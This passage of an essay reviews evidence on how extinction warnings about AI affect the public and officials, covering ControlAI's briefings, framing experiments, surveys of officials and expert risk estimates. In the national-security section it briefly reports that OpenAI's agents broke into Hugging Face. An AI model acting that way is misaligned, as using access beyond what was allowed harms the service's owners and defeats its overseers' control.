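The list of 125 names would not exist if ControlAI had not asked for signatures, but it is much harder to say how many signatories would have taken up the issue anyway. For example, Viscount Camrose, one of the supporters listed on ControlAI's website, was AI minister when Britain held the Bletchley summit and must have heard about catastrophic risk long before he signed.

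The forum post argues that ControlAI was clearly the main cause, since parliamentarians had spoken out this strongly only in Britain. This is some evidence, but Britain was also where a campaign had been asking them to speak out for the longest time. Britain also had the Bletchley summit, a state institute for testing AI and a governing party that had promised regulation. In September 2026, dozens of members of Congress spoke out within days of Coxon's resignation, although ControlAI had met only 18 members by May.

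A control group would help. ControlAI could have randomly chosen half of Parliament to contact first, then compared what the two halves said in debates and written questions six months later. Researchers have run similar field experiments with officials. It is too late for this in Britain, but ControlAI plans to expand to the rest of the G7 and could do it there.

ControlAI has also not published any measure of what parliamentarians believed before and after a briefing. Parliamentarians rarely tell a visitor that a meeting wasted their time, so García Martínez looks for actions such as signatures and introductions. These are better evidence than compliments, but a member may act because they now think extinction is a serious possibility or because they think regulation is sensible for other reasons.

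We also don't know whether the signatories understand AI progress any better than their colleagues. García Martínez advises campaigners to keep technical detail out of the pitch and use lines that politicians can repeat, such as "AI is grown, not built." This makes sense for busy people, and the line is a fair summary of how developers train models. But a member could repeat it without knowing what current systems can do, or how widely experts disagree about when superintelligence might arrive. Asking members a few questions before the briefing and again a month later would show what they had learned.

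## Experiments on how the public responds to extinction warnings

ControlAI had no comparison group, so its records can't show how much its briefings changed anyone's mind. Researchers studying the public can easily create comparison groups in a framing experiment by randomly assigning people to read different messages. If the groups are large, a clear difference between their answers almost certainly comes from the messages.

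### How far one warning moves people

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, paid Americans to read articles about AI and surveyed their views before and after, mainly to test whether language that makes AI sound human changes what people think of it. Some participants read that nobody fully understands how AI models "think", while others read that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. The wording made little or no difference to participants' views on losing control of AI or on the survey's other subjects.

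A separate group of 97 people read published articles about catastrophic dangers, including a passage that compared AI's potential power with that of nuclear weapons. Their views changed substantially in one sitting. The other 718 participants read neutral articles for comparison, so the change probably didn't come just from answering questions twice. But Hou and colleagues dropped anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right, so their result applies to people who read a warning carefully, which most people who come across one in the news probably don't do.

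*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, an informal poll by the research group AI Impacts, found a much smaller effect. The group asked Americans for the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered. Each person then read one of eleven short arguments and gave a probability again. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

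One of the eleven arguments was a decoy, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It did worse than most of the others at raising estimates, but two of the real arguments did even worse. Some people evidently change their estimate for reasons unrelated to the argument they have just read. For example, they may have forgotten their first answer, especially if they gave it by moving a slider.

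In an early round with 40 people, AI Impacts also printed counterarguments under each argument. Twenty-one people lowered their estimates and seven raised them. This is weak evidence, because the round was small and AI Impacts didn't assign people to it at random. But most framing experiments show people only one side, while a voter who hears Hinton's warning on the radio may hear LeCun dispute it the next day. The experiments may therefore overstate the effect of a warning in a public debate.

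### The audience at Harvard

The survey at Harvard in March 2026 had no comparison group. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute spoke for about 13 minutes on the book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised objections for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Soares and Kestin reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, so Soares helped assess his own talk.

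About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same questions before and after. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. The average rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, because most people didn't change their answer. The change depended heavily on how much people had already heard about the subject.

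| Familiarity before the talk | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

All these groups began with similar estimates, so a lower starting point doesn't explain why the newcomers' estimates rose more. The newcomers also became more confident in their answers than the rest of the audience did.

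These results are weak evidence that people who understand AI don't accept the argument. Only two of the ten experts lowered their estimates, and a difference that small could easily be chance. The other eight didn't change theirs, which is what we would expect of people who had heard the arguments before, whether the arguments are good or bad.

The result is hard to apply to other people because the participants selected themselves. They chose to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and 93% of them agreed beforehand that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a 2023 national poll and about 40% in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates. A more sceptical audience might have walked out, or it might have changed its views more because it had more to learn.

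Without a control group, we also can't tell how many people would have changed their answers anyway. The AI Impacts results suggest that some would, but those changes went up and down almost equally. At Harvard, 29 people moved up and six moved down, so the talk probably had an effect. Some of the shift may have been politeness towards the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. Forty people answered only the first survey, and they may include those who left unconvinced. The organisers could have addressed much of this by randomly assigning applicants to one of two evenings and surveying both groups after the first evening. *Paper Summary* describes an earlier study of American and Dutch readers that also had no control group, because everyone received the same material.

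### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Many critics accept that warnings change minds and object to them for that reason. They argue that attention is limited, so people who worry about extinction will worry less about the harm AI already does, such as discrimination and disinformation. Kayser-Bril's accusation that AI companies benefit from talk of catastrophe depends partly on this argument. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature that made the same objection: "[f]earmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive."

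Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the objection in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about either the existential risks, the immediate risks or the benefits of AI, and a control group saw none. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the New York Times so that writing style would not differ between the groups.

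The extinction headlines did make people more worried about extinction. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the critics were right, ratings of present harms should have fallen at the same time. The changes in those ratings were as follows:

| Rating of present harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
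|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood within ten years (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they occur (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of these six numbers points towards distraction. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, and at the usual significance threshold, chance alone would produce three or four apparent effects. They therefore applied a stricter threshold, which the fall of 0.42 narrowly missed. The third experiment was larger and found no fall, but it had no British participants, so we can't entirely rule out that extinction headlines distracted the British readers in the second.

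In the third experiment, participants in every group also thought present harms were more likely than existential ones. This is good evidence that seeing a few frightening headlines doesn't stop readers from caring about biased software.

The survey results are much weaker evidence about the attention of institutions, which many critics had in mind, than about that of individuals. Somebody filling in a survey can rate both dangers eight out of ten, but a committee with time for ten hearings can't hold ten on each, and an editor has only one front page. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". Her claim is more careful than the article's title and summarizes the evidence better.

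Governments' responses were mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks. At the Bletchley summit days later, three of the four roundtables on risk concerned misuse, sudden advances or loss of control. The International AI Safety Report dropped its coverage of bias and privacy in 2026. To test the objection properly, researchers would have to count hearings, news stories and grants before and after a burst of warnings, and separate the effect of the warnings from that of new AI models.

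### Extinction against jobs and children

People may take extinction risk seriously and still not want to act on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. On average, a participant would have seen each message about three times, alongside different messages.

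Messages about jobs scored highest, those about children also scored highly, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst subject for most groups, but it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons did moderately well, mainly with Trump voters and the oldest participants.

This method is good at ranking messages because respondents can't rate all of them highly. For the same reason, it can't show whether the lowest-ranked message works. Even if all 18 had persuaded people to call their senator, one would still have ranked last. Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group that saw no message, and they asked people to predict their own behaviour instead of observing it. They also tested only three sentences about extinction, a small sample of the possible messages. One odd message about an AI therapist sharply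 lowered the average for mental health, and a badly chosen sentence could have done the same to the average for existential risk.

Two of the four writers work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns for public pressure on AI policy, and a third works for the campaign agency Blue State. The writers say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, and they hope that anger about jobs and children will lead to safety testing, audits and liability rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. This makes their finding that extinction warnings did poorly more believable, since many of their allies would have preferred a better result. But the test also supported a strategy they wanted to promote.

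Some evidence for the strategy comes from California, where SB 53 passed on narrower arguments than SB 1047. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the strategy could stall. Legislators worried about chatbots and suicide might require parental controls, claim success and never move on to testing the most powerful models.

The researchers explain the poor result for extinction partly by arguing that people respond to what they can relate to their own lives, and extinction has no precedent. They acknowledge an apparent counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear war and influenced public opinion. They respond that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. This is plausible, but they admit that they haven't tested their psychological explanations on AI.

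In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Tabi Ward and her colleagues report giving 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia short stories about AI harms such as deepfakes and biased facial recognition. Some stories followed one victim and others gave statistics. Every version increased concern, but the stories about a victim increased it more. The most compelling one was about someone harmed by a nerve agent that AI had designed, and it was the only victim's story set in a hypothetical future. A danger can therefore be vivid even if it hasn't happened yet. Extinction is harder to make vivid this way, because a story about one victim leaves out most of what makes extinction different from other harms.

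Making a danger feel close doesn't always change what people want the government to do. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which some Americans wrote a story about their own lives with help from an AI system. In one experiment, with 1,007 participants, the story was about waiting 14 months for a specialist after a cut to medical training. In the other, with 894, it was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted daily life. Other participants read an expert's story on the same issue or wrote about something unrelated.

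Writing the personal story made both dangers feel closer than reading the expert's story did, by similar amounts (0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations). An effect that size would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 64th percentile. But support for policy rose by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites and only 0.16 for science funding. Compared with unrelated writing, the effect on support for science funding was too small to distinguish from zero. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a difference because science funding is more politically divisive. They also changed the policy questions between the experiments, so some of the gap may come from better measurement. Neither experiment was about AI, but the results suggest that a campaigner who makes extinction feel real may not increase support for a law.

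### Fear, hope and whether anything can be done

How people respond to warnings may depend partly on whether they think a remedy will work. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment with 1,200 Americans that Johanna Roniger ran for her master's degree at Oxford. She randomly assigned them to four groups. One read nothing about AI risk. The other three each read a different article explaining that future AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or by escaping control. The fearful article described only the danger, the hopeful one emphasised efforts to reduce it, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

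The fearful article raised perceptions of extinction risk most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. In the control group, 2% of people called the risk extremely high, compared with 9% of those who read the fearful article. The fearful article also produced the largest increase in support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

All three articles, however, increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest after the hopeful article, and according to an automatic summary on the forum where she posted her results, hope "creates greater support for AI regulation". But the differences between the three articles were small enough to be due to chance. The study is good evidence that a warning increases support for regulation, but only weak evidence that a hopeful warning increases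 it more.

Roniger found that people who felt more fear supported regulation more, so avoiding fear doesn't explain why the hopeful article did well. Its readers found it more credible and were more inclined to think regulation would work. This makes sense, because somebody who is terrified but thinks no law can help has little reason to want one. Research on health campaigns similarly suggests that frightening messages about smoking or disease tend to work better when they also tell people what they can do. In 2023 Hinton warned that AI might take over and said he had no simple solution, a message close to that of the fearful article. A campaigner with a bill to support can offer a message more like that of the mixed article.

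She used one article for each tone and wrote all three herself, so the articles may have differed in more than fear and hope. She also cautions that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Somebody should repeat the experiment with several articles of each kind before campaigners rely on its results.

### Who delivers the warning

A poll published by the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that one American adult in five trusts nobody for guidance on AI safety. Trusted sources included university researchers, international bodies, non-profit researchers and independent technology journalists, which seems to favour Hinton and Bengio over company heads. The institute campaigns with academics, so it had some interest in the answer. A survey of 2,519 Americans by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that trust in scientists varied by party, even though opinion on AI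 itself wasn't polarised.

But people who say they trust scientists may not change their minds when a scientist speaks. In an experiment about AI's effect on the environment, people responded similarly whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist. Among the eleven arguments that AI Impacts tested, the appeal to expert opinion did worst, behind even the decoy about music. Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages on jobs and children worked better when they described the risk than when they appealed to consensus.

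A reader of the AI Impacts results suggested a good explanation for why the argument from expert opinion failed. Participants shown this argument read that experts put substantial credence, "e.g. 5%", on human extinction. Before reading anything, the public's average estimate was 24% and the median was 11%, so 5% would have reassured many participants. If this is right, campaigners who quote the median researcher may lower the public's fears when they mean to raise them. The Statement on AI Risk avoids this problem because it gives no number, which may be one reason García Martínez finds it useful to hand to parliamentarians.

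None of these experiments showed people the same extinction warning attributed to different sources. Researchers could do this cheaply by crediting one paragraph to a Nobel laureate, an AI company's chief executive, an employee who had resigned, and no one, then comparing readers' answers. It is reasonable to guess that Coxon's resignation and Hinton's Nobel Prize made their warnings more persuasive to the public, but so far there is little experimental support for either guess.

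### How long the effect lasts

People in these studies generally answered right after reading or listening. A shift of a few points might disappear within days, and researchers wouldn't know unless they contacted the participants again.

Research on other subjects suggests that how long a message influences people depends on the kind of message. Alan Gerber and colleagues studied television advertisements that a 2006 campaign for governor of Texas had agreed to schedule partly at random. The advertisements strongly affected voters' preferences, but most of the effect was gone within about a week. Alexander Coppock and colleagues found in 2018 that newspaper opinion articles still influenced readers' views on policy a month later. An article gives people reasons they can remember, while an advertisement mostly leaves an impression, so we might expect a careful explanation of how people could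 lose control of AI to have a longer effect than a headline about doom. Nobody has shown this for extinction warnings.

Public interest in AI extinction has faded quickly in the past. Trippenbach and colleagues looked at Google searches for "AI extinction" between August 2021 and September 2025. Searches peaked when the Statement on AI Risk appeared in May 2023, and the Bletchley summit that November had little effect on them. They rose by a smaller amount in August 2025, after news of the death of a 16-year-old in California, while searches about AI and suicide rose much more. People can stay worried without searching, so search volume is a better measure of curiosity than of belief.

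Real campaigns also repeat their warnings, which a single reading can't reproduce. By 2026, most people in a control group had probably already heard some warning about AI, so an experiment measures the effect of one more. That effect may be much smaller than the combined effect of the earlier warnings.

### From a survey answer to a vote

Belief in the danger, support for regulation and willingness to act can change separately because each also depends on other things. A voter who puts the chance of extinction at 20% might still oppose a new federal agency because she distrusts the government or expects China to build dangerous AI anyway. Someone who thinks extinction is nonsense might want strict rules because a scammer cloned his mother's voice. Similarly, Roniger found that Republicans already perceived more risk from AI than other participants did but were less willing to regulate it.

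Concern about AI may not lead people to act. In focus groups held by Trippenbach and colleagues, people expressed deep concern about losing their jobs to AI but rarely connected it with politics, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility. This weakens the case for the message that had performed best in the test. Hoes and Gilardi came closer to observing behaviour by giving some participants the chance to sign a petition, but their article focuses on how people rated the risks.

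Support for regulation is also already high, so warnings have little room to increase it. The AI Policy Institute, which wants stronger rules, polled 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 and found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). Five months later, only 1% of voters told Buchanan's firm that AI had driven their vote. A politician who looks at both results can promise an off switch and still prioritise other issues, such as health care.

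Suppose a million people read a warning and it persuades 5% of them to support a bill. If half of those change back within a month, 25,000 supporters are left. If 1% of them would choose a candidate because of the bill, the warning has changed 250 votes, spread over many constituencies. A researcher could publish the initial 5% shift as a statistically significant success, but no incumbent would notice the change in votes. The calculation leaves out people who do more than vote. If 250 constituents telephoned the same office in one week, they might get its attention, but these experiments didn't require participants to call anyone.

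## What surveys and field experiments with officials show

Officials may respond to a warning differently from the public, since they hear from lobbyists, answer to party leaders and have to defend their votes. There is little direct evidence on how they respond. The few surveys of officials about AI rarely cover extinction, and nobody seems to have published an experiment measuring how an extinction warning changes what legislators believe or do.

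### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

The best survey for tracking change over time is *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). It covered 524 elected officials from American counties, municipalities and townships in spring 2022 and another 504 in May and June 2023, with the same questions each time. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two waves. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

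An 18-point rise is much too large to be chance in samples of this size. The second sample also had a slightly larger share of Republicans, which should have lowered support. But Hatz and colleagues didn't survey the same people twice, so they can't tell which officials changed their minds. After ChatGPT's release, officials worried about AI may also have been more willing to fill in a survey about it.

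The two waves can't show what caused the change. ChatGPT, GPT-4, the pause letter and Hinton's departure from Google all came in the year between them, and the Statement on AI Risk appeared on 30 May, while the second wave was under way. Monthly surveys might have shown whether support jumped in December 2022, after ChatGPT, or in the spring, after the warnings. Hatz and colleagues could still roughly check the statement's effect by comparing officials who answered before and after it appeared, though the two groups might differ in other ways.

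Officials' expectations changed less than their support for regulation. Officials answered questions about 17 specific effects of AI, from surveillance to physical health, and their answers showed no statistically significant change on any of them. Perhaps officials came to see AI as a matter for government because of ChatGPT, without changing their view of what AI would do. The survey could also have missed small changes, because each official answered only some of the questions. On a broader question about AI's overall impact up to 2100, negative answers rose from 35% to 55%. But this question was part of a separate experiment within the survey, and the main statistical analysis leaves it out.

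The 17 effects in the survey didn't include extinction or loss of control. The closest was war between great powers, which 56% of officials thought AI would make more likely. The survey is therefore good evidence that local officials became more willing to regulate AI, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they accepted the researchers' warnings of extinction. About 57% also thought their own local government was unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and just over half felt too poorly informed to make them.

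Of the officials surveyed, 72% wanted rules to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair, but 58% opposed a universal basic income, which Hinton had recommended to Downing Street.

### National security officials and extinction

One survey did ask about extinction. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 111 American national security specialists, 87% of whom work or have worked for the US government. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, collected the answers between 30 April and 15 July 2026, just before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

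| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| When will AGI arrive? | Median 2032 |
| When will superintelligence follow? | Median 2038, though 20 people said never |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33% |
| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050? | 26% of respondents said at least 10% |
| How likely is AI to cause human extinction within 50 years? | Most respondents said below 1% |

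The typical respondent thought there was a 33% chance of AI escaping human control but less than a 1% chance of it killing everyone. Respondents may expect people to regain control, or to survive without it. They may also have counted a brief incident like the Hugging Face break-in as AI operating outside human control. A campaigner who quoted only the 33% would badly mislead people about what these officials fear. Respondents also disagreed widely about the chance of AI escaping control, with the middle half of answers ranging from 15% to 75%.

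The respondents were not typical officials, since 93% of those who answered had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The institute invited 350 people through its professional networks and offered each $150 for completing the survey. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may contain too many people who think AI is important. The Future of Life Institute supported the survey, but if that had biased the results towards alarm, we would expect higher estimates of extinction risk.

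The institute presents one result less carefully. The survey asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept in exchange for the benefits of leading in AI. In the foreword, the retired general Jack Shanahan and the institute's head, Philip Reiner, write that a majority of respondents already put the risk at or above their own limit. But only 56 people gave usable answers about both the risk and their limit. Of these, 45% put the risk above their limit and 16% put the two in the same range. That is about 34 people, less than a third of the full sample. Many of the others said they were too uncertain to name a limit, a reasonable answer that the foreword's wording hides.

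72% of respondents put deliberate misuse by adversaries among their top three AI threats to national security, and 39% included people gradually ceding decisions to AI. This may help explain why Hendrycks presented superintelligence to this audience as a matter of rivalry between states.

### Members of Parliament and Congress

National legislators have answered fewer questions. YouGov surveyed 108 British MPs in May 2023 for Appraise, a network of AI policy professionals. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports that 44% were optimistic about AI, but only 23% felt they understood what it would mean for citizens and society. García Martínez's later briefings suggest that understanding remained poor. The survey's published summary covers jobs, fairness and the speed of development, but not extinction. Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do — And Not Do?* reports that 67% of MPs in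 a YouGov survey for Appraise were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content, which MPs can see for themselves.

Surveys of people who work in Congress have focused on what they expect to pass. In *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a Punchbowl News survey from April, 11% thought a federal AI framework was likely to pass before the end of that Congress, while 43% expected a law to protect children online. An earlier edition found that 13% expected AI regulation to pass that year. These answers are about political prospects rather than the danger, but an aide who thinks a bill has almost no chance has a good reason to spend the member's time on something else, even after a frightening briefing. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* describes another survey, in which 57% of aides wanted a mix of federal and state rules on AI, with almost no difference between the parties.

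Legislators' public statements are easier to collect than their private opinions. The forum post *what washington says about agi* used one language model to search for every member of Congress's statements about AI and another to score them. About 20 members seemed to take AGI seriously. The search found no substantial quotations from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. The author checked many of the quotations but calls the scores noisy. Some scores are also generous. One congressman is counted as taking AGI seriously for saying that AI is likely to be among the century's most consequential technologies, which someone could say without knowing about AGI. The post seems to predate the alarm of September 2026.

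The quotations are more useful than the scores because some members explain where their concern came from. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who was studying for a master's degree in machine learning, said that as long as thoughtful people "like Dr. Hinton" worried about the end of humanity, Congress couldn't ignore the risk, even if the chance was one in a thousand. Debbie Wasserman Schultz of Florida said that people who helped create the technology called it an existential threat, and added, "We might want to listen." This is good evidence that expert warnings influenced what at least two members said in public, without either needing to accept Hinton's probability.

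Other members took AGI seriously and drew the opposite conclusion. According to the author's notes, seven of the 21 members quoted worry mainly or only about losing an AI race to China. Convincing a legislator that very powerful AI is close could therefore make her want it built faster.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses what senators heard at a Senate subcommittee's six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, including the one where Bengio testified. The 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. Leach argues that they told stories about AI that made some kinds of regulation seem infeasible or even anti-American. She starts from the view that companies exaggerate what AI can do, so another researcher might interpret the same testimony differently, but her list of witnesses is harder to dispute. Two of the hearings were about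 journalism and election deepfakes, so the senators did not hear only about distant catastrophes. The transcripts can't show which witnesses they believed.

### Experiments from other policy fields

In 2023, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff published a rare field experiment on AI with officials. Working with a think tank, they emailed more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy. Some emails contained expert information, some told a story and others gave only a general introduction. The information and the stories increased engagement, such as clicks on links, by similar amounts. However, the emails weren't about extinction, and clicks don't show whether legislators changed their beliefs.

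The evidence on officials' beliefs and decisions comes from experiments on subjects other than AI. Jonas Hjort and colleagues worked with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one experiment, they found that mayors would pay to learn the results of policy research and changed their beliefs when they heard them. In another, they told randomly chosen mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This made the mayors' municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

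Ten points is a large effect for a short session, and it shows that information alone can change policy. But the mayors faced an unusually easy decision. The letters were cheap, they brought in money, researchers had already tested them, and a mayor could send them without asking a legislature. A senator who believes an extinction warning has no tested remedy to adopt, and most of the proposed ones would impose costs on powerful companies. Warnings about AI will probably have a smaller effect, except perhaps when the request is modest, such as a duty to report incidents.

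At workshops run by development banks, Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville showed policymakers and other development professionals the results of programme evaluations and recorded how the participants' estimates changed. The policymakers responded more to good news about a programme than to bad news. They also paid too little attention to how uncertain a result was. If one study found that a programme raised school attendance by 10 points, give or take 1, and another found 10 points, give or take 20, the second should change an official's mind much less, but people who neglect uncertainty would treat the two as similar.

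That is a serious problem for estimates of extinction risk, because an official might treat Hinton's gut feeling as if it were a measurement. The finding about good news is harder to apply. It might mean that officials discount warnings, but it came from people judging development programmes they probably hoped would work, and few legislators have that kind of attachment to AI.

Officials can't learn from a warning they never hear. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with local supporters who had donated to campaigns. They randomly chose which offices were told that the supporters were donors. Senior officials and staff attended three to four times as often when they knew this. The experiment measured access, not votes, but it suggests that AI companies' many meetings with ministers don't necessarily reflect better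 arguments. It also means that a campaign without money has to offer something else, such as a famous scientist or concerned constituents, though nobody has tested whether a Nobel laureate gets as much access as a donor.

### What voters want and what politicians think they want

Polls consistently find the public worried about AI. In a YouGov (2026) survey of 1,099 American adults, completed in early April, 54% said they felt cautious about advances in AI and 47% said they felt concerned. Respondents could choose several answers, so many who chose "concerned" may also have chosen "curious". *Brits Want to Ban 'Smarter Than Human' AI* (Perrigo, 2025) describes a British poll in which the public wanted much stricter rules than the government did. Poll respondents also tend to agree with extinction warnings when presented with them, as they did with the Statement on AI Risk in 2023.

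People rarely bring up AI extinction risk unprompted. In summer 2024 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 1,452 British adults to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It estimated that 9% of the British public would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction and 37% for pandemics. When YouGov offered people a list in 2023, 17% picked AI, even though they seem to have chosen only about two items each rather than three, which should have lowered the figure. Either many people don't think of AI until somebody mentions it, or they worry about sounding silly.

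Politicians hear both kinds of answer, prompted ones in campaigns' polls and mostly unprompted ones in letters from constituents. A legislator who sees a poll with 80% support for regulation but gets almost no letters about it may reasonably conclude that she can ignore the issue. Hardly anyone voted mainly on AI in the November 2026 election, so the result would have given her little reason to change her mind.

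Politicians may also be wrong about what their voters want. Broockman and Christopher Skovron surveyed candidates for American state legislatures and found that those in both parties thought their constituents were considerably more conservative than they actually were. If the same error applies to AI, politicians probably underestimate support for regulation. But the survey covered older and more familiar issues, and AI doesn't divide the parties in the same way.

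Correcting such errors can change votes. In 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled more than 10,000 people in New Mexico about a spending proposal and sent a random half of the state's 70 House members the results for their own districts. Those who received the results were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. The circumstances were favourable because the members were about to vote on the proposal. Most AI bills never reach a vote, and a legislator can agree with her constituents for years without having to act.

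A later attempt was less successful. Kalla and Ethan Porter invited 2,346 American legislators to look at an online summary of opinion in their districts. Only 11% did, and those who looked were no better at judging their constituents' views afterwards. Another national poll about AI is therefore unlikely to achieve much by itself, but a local result that arrives just before a vote might. Pollsters could produce one, since AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) describes a sample of 3,969 likely voters in eight states, an average of about 500 per state. Officials would have more reason to trust the figures if the pollster weren't also campaigning for AI rules.

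### How to test a briefing

Researchers could measure how briefings affect legislators with existing methods. The United States has more than 7,000 state legislators, and their bills, votes and speeches are public. The simplest design would be to invite a random half of the legislators to a briefing, but many would decline, which would make any effect harder to detect. If attending a briefing raised the chance that a legislator sponsors an AI safety bill from 5% to 15%, about the size of the effect in Brazil, and 30% of those invited attended, the invitation would raise sponsorship from 5% to only 8%. Researchers would need about 2,100 legislators for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small.

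Recruiting legislators who want a briefing, then randomly choosing half to get it now and half to wait six months, would take less work. Nearly everyone in the first group would attend, and the experiment would need only about 275 legislators. Three people working as fast as ControlAI's one employee in Canada could brief the first half in about four months. The results would apply only to legislators who are willing to listen, but those are the ones campaigners already brief.

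A good trial would include the following:

- A university, not the campaign, surveys everyone before the briefing, a month after it and again just before the second group's turn. If the survey doesn't mention the briefing, politeness towards the presenters is less likely to affect the answers.
- The survey asks separately about extinction, loss of control and when AGI might arrive, and has legislators rank AI against other issues. A few factual questions test whether they understand current systems and know that experts disagree.
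- Half of those briefed hear only the warning. The others also hear objections like LeCun's. This would show whether an honest account of the disagreement makes legislators less willing to act. It would need a larger sample, because the difference between two briefings is probably smaller than the difference between a briefing and none.
- Researchers who don't know who attended count bills, amendments, questions and speeches over the six months. They publish in advance which of these they will treat as the main result, so that nobody can pick the most flattering one afterwards.

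Legislators talk to each other, so a briefed senator may persuade a colleague who is still waiting for a briefing, which would make the trial understate the effect. Researchers could brief a large share of the willing members in some states and a small share in others, then check whether the waiting members behave differently between the two groups of states. Many legislators won't complete three surveys, so the public record is the safer main outcome. Officials should know that they are taking part in research, partly because their time belongs to the public.

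This trial could measure effects on belief, public positions and the introduction of bills, but probably not on whether bills become law. Passing a bill is a decision of the whole legislature, so researchers would have to assign whole states at random, and there are only 50. With 25 in each group, briefings would have to raise the share of states passing a law from 10% to more than 40% before the trial was likely to detect the effect.

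## How probabilities of extinction are produced and reported

Legislators briefed on extinction risk will probably ask how likely extinction is. Campaigners often answer that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance. That number comes from a survey and is roughly right, but the claim omits part of the question the researchers were asked.

### Where "half of AI researchers" comes from

In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 of them (17%) replied. For the main question of its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median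 for the worst outcome was 5%, with 48% of respondents giving it at least 10% and 25% giving it zero.

AI Impacts also asked random subsets of the respondents more direct questions. One group estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another estimated the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause this outcome, and their median estimate was 10%.

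In March 2023, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote in the New York Times that over 700 researchers had answered a survey and half of them gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. In a talk that month, Harris and Raskin shortened this to a 10% chance that humans go extinct because they can't control AI. The survey's question about losing control of AI had a median answer of 10%, but only 162 people answered it.

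AI Impacts chose the 162 at random from its respondents, so the margin of error from sampling is only about eight percentage points. Dropping "disempowerment" matters more than the small sample. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, acknowledges in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that nobody knows how much of the probability people place on literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests the fraction is low.

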